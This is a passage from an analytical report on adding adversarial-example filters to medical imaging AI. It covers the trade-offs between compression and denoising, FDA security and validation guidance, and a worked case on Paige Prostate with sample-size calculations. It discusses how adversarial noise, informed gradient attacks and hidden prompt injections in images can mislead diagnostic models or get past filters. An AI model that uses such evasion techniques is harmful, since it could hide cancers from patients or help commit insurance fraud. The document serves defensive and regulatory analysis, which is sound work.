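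European radiologists have been more permissive. The European Society of Radiology accepts lossy compression if it does not affect diagnosis, and sets no limits of its own. Its 2011 paper lists the compression ratios that national radiology societies in Britain, Canada and Germany had accepted in 2008 and 2009. A ratio of 20 means the compressed file is one-twentieth of the original size.

| Image | Britain | Canada (JPEG) | Germany |
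|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| CT of the head | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| MRI | 5 | 24 | 7 |

The British and German societies allowed more compression for mammograms than for any other image in the table, while the United States forbids it specifically for mammograms. Part of the explanation is that the compression ratio is a poor measure of damage to the tissue in the image. A small breast on a large detector leaves much of the image empty, and the empty part compresses to almost nothing. Legal risk also contributes to the American caution. In the Radiology Business article, the researcher Destounis calls breast imaging "a highly litigious area".

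Canada has since reversed its position on lossy compression of mammograms. Health Canada's *Safety Code 36* (2013) bars it until studies show that it does not compromise diagnosis. Fleming and colleagues' 2026 guidelines call for "absolutely no lossy compression", although the same association once accepted a ratio of 25. The guidelines are presented as principles of practice rather than rules, so a radiologist may depart from them.

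None of these documents appears to forbid a filter inside diagnostic software. They cover the images that facilities store, exchange and give to radiologists, and a filter that changes only the model's copy leaves those images intact. If the filter sat between the scanner and the archive, however, an American facility would no longer have the original mammogram it must keep. Health Canada similarly allows user-processed images to support the interpretation of mammograms sent elsewhere for reading, but not to replace the originals. This distinction would be harder to apply to software that cleared mammograms without a radiologist, because only the filtered copy would have been interpreted.

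### Slides that are already compressed

In pathology, scanners routinely save slides as lossy JPEG files because an image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels takes up 30 gigabytes uncompressed. Pathologists read the compressed images, and developers train and test their models on compressed images too. The models' performance figures therefore already include the effect of compression, and there may be no uncompressed original to compare with.

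A pathology product can therefore perform as claimed on images that have lost some detail, which weakens any argument that altering pixels is unacceptable in principle. But the maker's evidence covers only the compression already in use, so it does not show that further loss is harmless. In Fasulo and colleagues' test, JPEG compression slightly lowered the classifier's performance on unattacked images.

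Compressing an image twice can do more damage than the second compression would do alone. The European Society of Radiology warns that an image compressed to one-tenth of its size, decompressed, and then compressed to one-twentieth by a different method may look far worse than one compressed directly to one-twentieth. A maker who adds JPEG as a defence should therefore test it on files from each scanner the product supports, since scanners may use different compression settings.

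### When a filter is worth its cost

A filter can cost some patients a diagnosis and save others from an attack, so its value depends on how common attacks are. Let $a$ be the share of diseased patients whose images someone has attacked. The filter lowers sensitivity by $\Delta$ on clean images and raises it by $g$ on attacked ones. It finds more disease overall if

$$a\,g > (1-a)\,\Delta, \quad\text{which means}\quad a > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta+g}$$

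With $\Delta$ = 0.01 and $g$ = 0.5, the break-even share is about 2%. At that share, 200 of 10,000 patients with cancer would have attacked images. Filtering would restore 100 of those patients' diagnoses and cause 98 cancers to be missed among the other 9,800 patients. If only 10 of the 10,000 had attacked images, it would restore 5 diagnoses and cause about 100 cancers to be missed.

The table shows the break-even share for other values. A $g$ of 0.05 represents an attacker who knows about the filter and gets past it most of the time.

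| Sensitivity lost on clean images (Δ) | Filter restores 0.5 | Filter restores 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 50% |

The same formula works for accuracy or specificity. In Ankile and colleagues' tests, adding noise without denoising lowered accuracy by 21 points on clean images and raised it by 52 points on attacked ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than 29% of images were attacked. A filter that improved results on clean images would be useful even without attacks.

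No attacks have been publicly confirmed in real care, so the true share is probably far below 2%. Suppose it is one in 10,000 and $g$ = 0.5. The filter then helps only if $\Delta$ is below 0.00005, or one lost diagnosis in 20,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a maker would need about 60,000 diseased cases with no lost diagnoses. At low attack rates, a maker can't realistically prove that a filter does more good than harm, even if it does.

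The break-even share can rise if a radiologist also reads the image. Adversarial noise can hide a large, obvious tumour from the model, while a filter is most likely to hide small, faint lesions that a radiologist may miss too. Suppose the radiologist catches 90% of the tumours hidden by an attack and half of the lesions hidden by the filter. Then $g$ falls to 0.05 and $\Delta$ to 0.005, and the break-even share rises from 2% to 9%. If the radiologist caught the same share of both, $g$ and $\Delta$ would shrink in proportion and the break-even share would stay at 2%.

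One objection to the calculation is that attackers choose their victims. An attack on every image at one hospital would expose all its patients but might affect only 0.1% of patients in the country, which would make the filter look pointless on average. A known weakness may attract attackers, so the share of patients affected could rise after a maker decides that it is too low to matter. The calculation also counts every missed diagnosis equally, but someone who targets a single patient may pick a case where the error does the most harm.

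The filter's harm is just as uneven. An average loss of one percentage point could mean a loss of ten points among the tenth of cancers that show up only as tiny calcifications, and none among the rest. Reporting only the average would hide this, so makers should break down test results by lesion size and type.

Both problems are reasons to do the calculation separately for each use. A hospital where radiologists read every scan may have almost no attacks and much to lose from missed calcifications. An insurer that uses similar software to approve payments deals with people who have a financial motive to cheat, and attacks could plausibly exceed 2% of claims. Specificity would usually be the relevant measure for the insurer, because a dishonest doctor wants healthy patients to look ill. A filter could therefore be worthwhile in the insurer's software and harmful in the hospital's, even if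 both used the same model.

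## What the FDA asks of AI device makers

To sell diagnostic software with a built-in filter in the United States, a company has to explain the filter to the FDA. The most detailed official advice is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what to include in an application to market an AI device. The draft covers security and validation, both of which a filter affects, but it doesn't mention filters against adversarial examples.

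### Threats and suggested defences

The FDA's draft guidance lists seven risks to AI models that a cyberattack could cause or worsen, including model theft, leaks of patient data and model evasion. It gives examples of defences for three groups of threats.

| Threat | Defences the FDA suggests considering |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning (false or altered data) | Authenticating and cleaning the data, detecting anomalies, checking that files are unchanged, adversarial training |
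| Forged data that make a model biased or overfitted | Authenticating the data, monitoring performance, limiting what the model can reveal about any one record |
| Model evasion | Adversarial training, strict input verification |

The FDA lists data cleaning as a defence against poisoning but not against evasion. The list only gives examples, so a maker can still propose a filter against evasion, though it will probably have to explain its choice more than a maker that uses a listed defence.

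The FDA asks device makers that use adversarial training to explain how they manage the trade-off between robustness and performance, because the technique can make a model less accurate. An image filter can also reduce accuracy, so a reviewer would have the same reason to ask about it.

The draft doesn't say how much accuracy a maker may give up, or how accurate the model must remain under attack. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget or an attack method either.

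### What fuzz and penetration tests can find

The FDA asks makers to explain why their security testing suits the risks of their model, and sets two tests as the minimum. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the software malformed inputs, such as a DICOM file whose header gives the wrong image size, and checks whether the software crashes or malfunctions. In penetration testing, security specialists try to break in, for example by guessing the password to the AI server or intercepting scans on the network.

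Both tests are useful, because an outside attacker usually has to reach an image before altering it. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans inside a hospital in a penetration test. But neither test necessarily measures robustness. An adversarial example is a well-formed file, so the software opens it normally but gives a wrong answer, and a dishonest doctor who submits altered photographs to an insurer doesn't need to break in.

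Adding random changes to valid images would not fill the gap. In the toy model described earlier, random noise of one brightness level hid the tumour about once in three and a half million attempts. A tester who tried a million random patterns would have about a 75% chance of finding none that hid it, while an attacker who followed the gradient would succeed at the first attempt.

The FDA also discusses robustness under validation, where it asks makers to assess "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" in proportion to the risk. An appendix mentions that rotation, changes in light intensity and random noise can affect image classifiers. A maker could test for these mostly ordinary variations and carry out the two security tests without trying a gradient attack.

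The draft's two tests are only a minimum. A maker that lists evasion as a threat still has to explain how its testing addresses that threat, and a fuzz test would address it poorly. The maker could also ask its penetration testers to attack the model with adversarial images. But a penetration test usually produces a list of weaknesses, which depends on the testers' skill and time. If they find nothing, the model may be robust or they may have missed the right attack. A robustness test is easier to interpret because it measures the model's accuracy against a specified attack of a specified strength.

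### A filter counts as part of the device

The FDA asks device makers to describe all pre-processing, meaning any step that changes the input before it reaches the model. It gives normalisation as an example, and a filter belongs in the same category. Makers should describe their algorithms in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model, so they can't keep a filter secret from the agency.

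The FDA lets device makers leave trade secrets out of the public summary of an application. But it also encourages them to publish a model card, a short description of the device. The agency's example card includes the model's architecture, which can make a transfer attack more effective. Model cards are optional, so makers can weigh how much the information would help hospitals judge a product against how much it could help an attacker.

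The FDA's most important request for filters is that makers process test data only in ways that represent what the model will encounter in real use, and show that the processing matches the finished device. A maker that sells a product with a filter should therefore test it with the filter on, at the same settings. Makers may still clean training data, for instance by removing duplicates and incomplete records.

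With JPEG compression as a filter, Fasulo and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.925 on clean images and 0.732 under a weak attack. A maker that used this filter would have to report both figures, because pairing the 0.732 with the unfiltered model's 0.940 on clean images would combine the best results of two different products.

The FDA also asks makers to list any differences between the version they tested and the version they will sell, and to assess how these might affect safety and effectiveness. A maker that adds a filter after its clinical study but before applying to the FDA has to list the filter and assess its effects. Separate rules cover changes to a product already on the market.

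The work needed to produce new evidence depends on the kind of study. If the maker is testing the model alone, it can run stored test images through the new version, which mainly takes computing time. For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the FDA says the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the software. Repeating one means paying radiologists to read the cases again. A maker might argue that the filter changes too few results to invalidate the old study, but the draft gives no threshold for this.

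The FDA wants makers to keep test data away from the people developing the model. If a team tries ten filter strengths on stored test images and keeps the best one, it has tuned the product to those images, and the final score will probably be too high. The team should choose the filter using development data and then run the test once.

In the draft, the FDA also asks for results broken down by patient group, type of disease, hospital and imaging equipment. A breakdown by type of finding could show that a filter erases small calcifications. But the FDA asks for enough patients to give a statistically reliable result only in groups about which the maker makes a specific claim. Suppose a test includes 20 cancers visible only as small calcifications, and the product finds 16 of them with the filter on. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. If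 the product found 90% of such cancers without the filter, the test can't show whether the filter has made it worse.

### Defences that reject images or give random results

Input verification does not change the image, but it can leave a patient without a result. The FDA discusses a similar problem with software that discards poor-quality images before the model processes them. The discarded images may be the difficult ones. In the agency's hypothetical example, two products use the same model to detect skin disease from phone photographs, and the one that discards more images appears more accurate.

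The FDA recommends that makers examine the share of discarded images and recalculate the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. Makers can do the same calculation for images rejected by a detector of adversarial images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. Suppose a product with that error rate examines 1,000 patients with a disease, rejects 30 of their images and finds the disease in 912 of the other 970. Its sensitivity is 94.0% if the maker ignores the rejected images and 91.2% if it counts them as missed cases. The lower figure is deliberately pessimistic, since a hospital could send the rejected images to a radiologist.

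Diffusion purifiers raise another problem because their results can vary from run to run. The FDA asks makers, where feasible and appropriate, to measure repeatability, which is how closely repeated results agree under the same conditions. If a purified scan has a 90% chance of being flagged on each run, two runs will disagree 18% of the time.

The maker could use the same random numbers every time, which would make the results repeatable. But in earlier tests, purifiers' resistance to attack came mainly from their randomness, so an attacker who learned the numbers could defeat much of the defence. Taking a majority vote over many runs would keep the randomness and make the results more consistent, but it would require more computing.

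### Which requirements are binding

The AI draft is non-binding guidance and will remain so when final. Every page carries the words "Draft – Not for Implementation". It was still unfinished in October 2026, when the FDA made completing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. That fiscal year ends in September 2027. The FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

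The main binding rule on security is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added it in December 2022, and it covers applications submitted since 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Diagnostic AI that receives scans over a hospital network will usually qualify.

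The maker of a cyber device must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities discovered after sale and list the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates and patches. Failing to meet either of these last two requirements is a prohibited act under federal law.

Section 524B doesn't mention adversarial examples or set a robustness test. However, the FDA says the security recommendations in its draft AI guidance are meant to help makers of cyber devices meet their obligations under the section. A maker that ignored evasion attacks could therefore face questions about whether it had met those legal obligations, but this depends on the FDA's interpretation of the section.

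The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives more general advice on meeting section 524B. The guidance is final and replaced a June 2025 version, but it isn't binding either. It applies to devices with or without a network connection. According to a transcript by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA expects the amount of security documentation to grow with a device's cybersecurity risk. For example, a thermometer that helps control a safety-critical system needs much more documentation than a simple, unconnected one.

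One of the guidance's security objectives is authenticity, which includes data integrity. A digital signature on each scan would serve this objective, but a filter would not. The FDA also says makers should treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as reasonably foreseeable. Attacks on pathology foundation models have already been published, so a maker that builds on one of these models would struggle to argue that evasion was unforeseeable.

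The duty to validate a device is much firmer than the FDA's advice on evasion. The FDA's binding quality management regulation incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires makers to validate that a product can meet the requirements of its intended use. According to the Innolitics transcript, this includes validating the software. A cautious company therefore has a reason to leave a filter out, because makers have a clear legal duty to show that a device still works with the filter but no equally clear duty to show that it resists adversarial examples.

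The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device. An insurer's program that checks medical images solely to decide on payment may fall outside that definition, even though Finlayson and colleagues expected fraud against such programs to be the most likely use of adversarial examples.

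### What reviewers ask in practice

Non-binding documents can still influence a review. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices since the draft appeared. Some concerned products that don't connect to the internet, including devices with only a USB port. This is weak evidence about the size of the increase, because the law firm gives no figures and sells advice on the subject. The article's examples are control of data, data poisoning and access to personal information, so it is unclear how often reviewers ask about evasion.

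The firm also links the increase to AAMI CR515:2025, a consensus report on security risks specific to medical devices that use machine learning. The report comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards organisation, and the FDA recognised it in March 2026. It describes 15 types of threat, from corrupted training data to compromised software libraries. These include adversarial evasion, which the report classes as a threat during use, and an attack that changes the model's answer directly, which no image filter could stop.

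CR515 supplements SW96, AAMI's standard for managing security risks in medical devices. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, CR515 helps makers work out how someone might attack the model, how the attack could harm patients and which defences suit each stage of the product's life. FDA recognition doesn't make CR515 compulsory, and the firm mentions no minimum accuracy under attack in its summary.

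The FDA has developed policy through individual reviews before. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency authorised the first advance plans for software changes in about 2020, years before Congress explicitly gave it that power. Makers may similarly learn what the FDA expects on adversarial robustness from reviewers' questions, well before it publishes a final rule or guidance. They can also ask for feedback on their testing plans before applying, through the FDA's Q-Submission Program.

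### Generative AI devices

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its discussion paper about devices that generate content such as text. It has even less force than the AI draft. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects in applications.

The paper is relevant to imaging because companies are developing software that writes radiology reports. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two chest X-ray products that the FDA accepted into its Breakthrough programme in 2026, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The programme helps developers of promising devices work with the agency, but acceptance doesn't permit them to sell the product. Cognita's product is a vision-language model,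 the type of model that Clusmann and colleagues misled with instructions hidden in images.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposed tests in detail. One checks whether a device stays within its intended role when a user tries to manipulate it, including through prompt injection. A device also fails this test if it refuses too many legitimate requests. Another test covers robustness to repeated runs, rephrased questions and changes in the order of the input. The consultancy's summary of these two tests doesn't specifically mention text hidden in a scan or noise added to its pixels.

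The FDA would apply these tests to the finished product, not to the underlying model alone. This matters for security because the protections a maker adds around a general-purpose model can fail. The amount of testing would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring.

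The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies bring software to market, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical that the FDA will do this, because it has suggested similar trade-offs before and been reluctant to make them.

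Monitoring is better at detecting gradual change than attacks. If a new scanner lowers accuracy across a hospital, regular checks have a good chance of revealing it. An attack on one patient may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and checking a small sample of cases would probably miss it. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of a device's results and recognised every attack they saw, they would still have only about a 10% chance of finding any of ten attacked cases. Devices would therefore still need to be tested against known attacks before sale.

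The consultation drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device operates and the consequences of its errors. The Chamber warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI, so firmer proposals may follow within the year.

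### Should there be a minimum score under attack?

Lenz also criticises the discussion paper for discussing how to test generative devices without explaining how makers should set design inputs, the specific requirements that a product has to meet. A maker normally sets these first and derives the pass marks for its tests from them. The same gap applies to adversarial robustness. "The device must resist model evasion" is too vague to test. A usable requirement might be that sensitivity stays above 85% when an attacker who knows the filter changes each pixel by up to two brightness levels.

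The FDA could write such a requirement for all imaging AI, but a single required score would suit few products. Some software only moves urgent scans up the worklist of a radiologist, who still makes the diagnosis, while other software clears mammograms unaided. The right perturbation budget also depends on the image and on how an attacker could reach it. A strict universal score might harm patients by pushing makers to use stronger filters, which hide more disease in ordinary images.

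Whether a device met a fixed score would also depend on the attack used to test it. Researchers first measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 70.64%, and Du and colleagues later measured it at 42.75% with exact gradients. If a regulator had required 60%, the defence would have passed the first test and failed the second, with no change in its security. A maker could also tune its product to the attack named in the rule and remain vulnerable to others.

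If makers decide how to test their own devices, a company can choose an easy attack, report a high score and describe its product as robust. Without common rules for testing, a reviewer would struggle to compare two applications, and a hospital would find it even harder.

It would be better to standardise how makers test and let the pass mark vary with the risk. The FDA already does something similar for diagnostic accuracy. In its draft guidance on AI, it sets no single sensitivity that every device must reach, but asks makers to choose their success criteria before the study and justify them clinically. For evasion attacks, it could ask makers to state in advance what they assume an attacker knows and can change, test the complete device against attacks designed for its defences, and report accuracy on clean images using the same settings as in the attack tests.

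If one type of device proved to need a firm minimum, the FDA could impose one on that type alone. When the FDA creates a new device type through the De Novo route, it can attach special controls, which are conditions that later products of the same type must also meet.

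## Adding a filter to prostate cancer software already on the market

Paige Prostate is software that looks for cancer on whole-slide images of prostate biopsies. The FDA authorised it in September 2021 through the De Novo route. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate* makes the evidence public, so we can work out what adding a defensive filter to a real product would involve.

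Suppose Paige.AI, the maker of Paige Prostate, wants to add a denoising filter to protect the software from adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues attacked two of the company's foundation models but did not test Paige Prostate, so it is unclear how vulnerable the product is.

### What the FDA authorised

The pathologist first reads the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis, then displays the software's result. The software classifies the slide as suspicious or not suspicious for cancer, and on a suspicious slide it marks the most suspicious spot. If the pathologist found no cancer or was unsure, the mark prompts a second look. The pathologist still makes the final diagnosis.

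The authorisation covers slides scanned with one model, the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, and displayed in Paige's own viewer. It also covers one locked version of the software, which does not learn from new cases. Innolitics, which hosts a copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives the results of three studies.

| Study | Cancer slides | Benign slides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 311 | 417 | Sensitivity 94.5%, specificity 94.0% |
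| Each slide scanned on three scanners | 35 | 36 | All three results correct for 35 cancer slides and 30 benign slides |
| Pathologists without and then with the software | 171 | 356 | Sensitivity 89.5% without, 96.8% with; specificity 88.4% without, 89.5% with |

Sixteen pathologists took part in the reader study, 14 of them generalists. Each read every slide alone and then immediately again with the software's result. A "defer" answer, meaning the pathologist wanted more information, counted as positive. Sensitivity rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4), and individual gains ranged from 0.6 to 24.0 points. Most of the improvement came from pathologists changing "no cancer" to "defer". The small rise in specificity was not statistically significant.

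The published account, *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence augmented pathology diagnosis demonstrates significant gains*, covers 18 pathologists and 610 slides. The FDA's analysis also started from 610 slides but kept only one per patient. The agency expected the benefit per patient to be substantially below 7.3 points, because a patient often has 12 to 14 biopsies and pathologists can order extra stains when they are unsure.

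The reader study also suggests how much harm an attack could do. If an attacker made the software miss every cancer, pathologists would still have their own reading, so sensitivity would fall back towards 89.5%. It could fall further if a false "not suspicious" result reassured them. In the study, each pathologist changed on average fewer than one of the 171 cancer slides from "cancer" or "defer" to "no cancer" after seeing the software's result. But the software was usually right, so this is weak evidence of how pathologists would react to an attack.

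A filter could affect specificity as well as sensitivity. The FDA's summary attributes the 25 false alarms in the test of the software alone to scan blur, pen marks and other artefacts, and a smoothing filter also adds blur. The reader study can't show how much this would matter, because it excluded slides with blur or other scanning faults.

### The special controls and later products

When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, it set special controls that every later product of the same type must also meet. They are now in federal regulation 21 CFR 864.3750, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (eCFR). The label must name the type of tissue, the scanner and the viewing software, and tell pathologists to use the product alongside a complete reading of the slide. The maker must also describe situations in which the product may fail, such as poor image quality.

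The required evidence closely resembles Paige's. A maker must test the software's output on difficult cases, measure how results vary between scanners and operators, and compare pathologists' performance with and without the product. The regulation doesn't require a test with adversarial examples. It also sets no minimum sensitivity and leaves the FDA to decide whether performance is acceptable.

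The controls require a risk management plan that deals with security weaknesses in third-party software, including the risks of "corrupted image data" and "degraded image quality". An attack through such software could corrupt the image. A maker that added a filter to control this risk would therefore also have to check that the filter did not degrade the image, as a strong one could.

Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* compares Paige Prostate with three later products, of which only Galen Second Read falls under the same regulation. The FDA cleared Galen Second Read in January 2025 through the 510(k) route, which requires showing equivalence to an existing device. According to Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, it uses the Philips scanner, as Paige Prostate does, but shows a heatmap of suspicious tissue instead of a single spot. It rechecks cases that a pathologist has already diagnosed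 as benign, so if a filter hid a cancer from the software, the pathologist would already have missed it.

The other two products are of new types, with their own regulations. Genius Cervical AI screens cervical cell samples, and ArteraAI Prostate predicts how a patient's prostate cancer will develop. According to the FDA summary hosted by Innolitics, its developers trained it on clinical trial data showing which patients' cancer had spread and which patients had died of it. A pathologist can check a marked spot by looking at it but can't check a prognosis that way, so if a filter shifted ArteraAI's predictions, the change would be harder to notice.

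### Is the filter just a security update?

Under a binding federal regulation, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before selling a device with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The regulation also applies to most devices authorised through the De Novo route. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is non-binding guidance that uses a series of questions to explain how to apply the regulation.

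The FDA first asks whether the maker is changing the software solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other impact on the software or device. If so, the maker probably needs no new 510(k) and can document the change instead. The agency gives two examples, a patch that removes a security flaw and an update that adds encryption and passcodes for remote users, neither of which changes the image the software analyses.

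Paige's filter would have a security purpose, but it would have difficulty meeting the condition of no other impact. On a strict reading, any filter fails because it changes the pixels the model receives for every patient. A more generous reading would consider only the output, so a filter could pass if every slide kept the same result and the same marked spot. The guidance doesn't specify which reading is right, but under it, makers should go on to the remaining questions if they find any incidental effect on other parts of the software or device.

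A denoiser would probably fail the condition even on the generous reading, because some slides will score close to the threshold for "suspicious". In the FDA's summary, even switching between scanners of the same model changed the result for 6 of the 36 benign slides. Paige could argue that the filter changes no more results than a new scan does, but that would only show that the effect is small, and the condition requires no effect.

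Testing also couldn't fully prove that the filter had no effect. Even if the filter changed none of the results for the 728 slides in the test of the software alone, the true rate of changed results could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

The FDA next asks whether the change only restores the product to its authorised specification, which a new filter does not. It then considers risk, and a new 510(k) is likely to be necessary if the change adds either a cause of serious harm that the existing product does not effectively control or a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm. A filter could cause serious harm by erasing a small cancer, and it could be a necessary safeguard if it stops an attack.

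The FDA accepts that a redundant safeguard probably needs no new 510(k), and Paige might argue that the filter is redundant because the pathologist's own reading already controls both risks. But if pathologists reliably catch the cancers that an attacker hides from the software, there is little reason to add the filter. If they don't, the filter is a necessary safeguard and Paige should expect to submit a 510(k).

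The last question is whether the change could significantly affect clinical performance. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker improves the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The maker needs a new 510(k) because the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity change, even though the change is an improvement. Good test results do not remove the requirement, because the rule covers changes that *could* have a significant effect. The maker can use tests only to confirm an earlier, reasoned judgement that a significant effect was unlikely.

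Paige would therefore probably need a new 510(k) for a filter that changes the software's results, and could sell the filtered version only after the FDA cleared it. Innolitics lists 264 days for the original review of Paige Prostate and 267 days for Galen Second Read. Those were new products, so a review of one change might be quicker. Sales in Europe would depend on separate rules about modifications.

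A new submission could also lead the FDA to review the product's cybersecurity again. The FDA reviewed Paige Prostate against its 2014 cybersecurity guidance, whereas the FDA summary for ArteraAI cites the 2023 edition. According to Hogan Lovells, a maker whose change may affect cybersecurity must now submit all the security documents required for a new device. The FDA asks for less when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it gives the example of a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. A filter is arguably that kind of change, but Paige would be adding it for security, and the FDA says it will consider known security concerns as well as the type of change.

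### Three places to put the filter

Paige could filter the image as it leaves the scanner, so that the model and the pathologist both receive the filtered version. This is the worst of the three designs. Adversarial noise misleads the model, not the pathologist, so filtering the pathologist's copy adds little protection. Any detail the filter removes is also lost to both, so the pathologist's reading is no longer an independent check.

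This design would also need the most evidence. The eCFR has a separate regulation for the systems that create and display slide images, and the FDA treats slide-viewing software as a different device type from AI that analyses the images. Paige would have to show both that pathologists can diagnose from filtered slides and that its software still works. A reader study as large as the original would involve 16 pathologists each reading 527 slides twice, or 16,864 readings in total.

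The second design filters only the copy of the slide that the model analyzes, so the pathologist can still check the marked spot on the original. Paige would have to repeat the test of the software alone and the comparison between scanners, and test the filtered product against an attacker who knows about the filter. It is less clear whether Paige would also have to repeat the reader study. If the filtered software gives nearly the same results on the same slides, pathologists should benefit about as much as before.

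However, similar overall accuracy would not be enough to show this. Suppose the filtered software misses ten more tiny cancers but finds ten more large ones. Its sensitivity is unchanged, but pathologists would probably have found the large cancers anyway, so the product has become less useful. Paige would need to compare results slide by slide and look closely at the cancers that pathologists tend to miss.

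In the third design, the software analyses both the original image and a filtered copy. It reports the result from the original and raises a flag if the two results disagree. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector makes a similar comparison, but adds noise instead of applying a filter. Because the original result doesn't change, the existing evidence for it remains valid. This makes the third design the easiest to defend as a pure security measure, especially if the flag goes only to the hospital's security staff.

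A flag shown to the pathologist would be a new output that could influence the diagnosis. The FDA has a device type for AI that flags artefacts in slide images without diagnosing disease, and such products need a 510(k). A security flag is not quite the same, but the comparison suggests a maker can't avoid review simply by saying its alert is not a diagnosis.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the paperwork. Suppose the two results disagree on 4% of slides when nobody is attacking. A patient with 12 biopsies, each on its own slide, would have a 39% chance of at least one flag if the disagreements were independent. Pathologists might soon ignore the flags. Paige could raise the threshold for a flag, but would then miss more attacks. An attacker who knew about the filter could also look for noise that fools the model on both copies.

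Filtering only the model's copy offers more protection if the filter works, because it can correct the result instead of just flagging it as doubtful. But in earlier tests, informed attackers defeated many filters. Unless Paige had a filter that withstood such attacks, the third design would be better because it puts less of the product's proven performance at risk.

### How many slides would prove that the filter is safe?

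Suppose Paige filters only the model's copy and wants to show that sensitivity has not fallen by 2 percentage points or more. It can run the same cancer slides through the old and new versions. Slides on which both versions are right, or both are wrong, do not affect the difference in sensitivity. What matters is the share on which they disagree, $d$. If $m$ is the fall that the maker wants to exclude, the approximate number of cancer slides needed is

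$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{m^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.04}{0.02^2} = 784$$

This illustrative calculation assumes that the software versions with and without the filter disagree on 4% of cancers. Using 1.96 means that a filter that lowers sensitivity by 2 percentage points has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Using 0.84 gives a filter that causes no overall loss of sensitivity an 80% chance of passing.

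With 784 slides, the versions would disagree on about 31. The filter would pass if the version with it missed 17 of those cancers and found the 14 that the old version had missed, but it would fail if those numbers were 18 and 13.

Paige would need about 2.5 times as many cancer slides as it had in the test of the software alone (311) and 4.6 times as many as in the reader study (171). If it reused the 311 slides, a harmless filter would have a 42% chance of passing. The original studies were large enough to establish that the product worked, but Paige would need more data to show that a small change did no harm.

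The 4% is a guess. When the same scanner imaged the 35 cancer slides in the repeat-scan study three times, about 2% of the pairs of results disagreed. Using 4% therefore assumes that the filter changes results about twice as often as rescanning does. The table shows how the number of cancer slides depends on this assumption and on the size of the fall.

| Cancers on which the versions disagree | To exclude a 2-point fall | To exclude a 1-point fall |
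|---|---|---|
| 2% | 392 | 1,568 |
| 4% | 784 | 3,136 |
| 8% | 1,568 | 6,272 |

The formula also assumes that the filter does not lower sensitivity overall. If it lowered sensitivity by 1 point, Paige would need about 3,136 slides for an 80% chance of showing that the drop was less than 2 points.

Small cancers would need a separate check. Almost half of the cancer slides in the test of the software alone had tumours of 0.5 mm or less. If half of the 784 new slides did too, and the two versions disagreed on 4% of them, the test could rule out only falls larger than about 2.8 points in that group. Ruling out a 2-point fall would take 784 slides of small tumours.

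Paige would also need benign slides to check specificity. In the comparison between scanners, about 11% of the pairs of results for benign slides disagreed. If the filter changed results that often, ruling out a 2-point fall in specificity would take about 2,180 benign slides. This estimate is rough because the 11% figure comes from only 36 slides.

These numbers are large, but a company with a big slide archive could manage them. Paige trained the model on 33,543 slides, though it could not reuse those for the test. The original studies took each slide's diagnosis from existing pathology reports, so no one had to diagnose the slides again. Checking the spot the software marks would take more work. For the original test, three pathologists outlined the cancer by hand, and a mark in the wrong place counted as a miss. Misplaced marks made up 8 of the software's 17 misses, so a filter that moved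 the mark could lower sensitivity even if every slide kept the same classification.

### Could an advance plan cover the filter?

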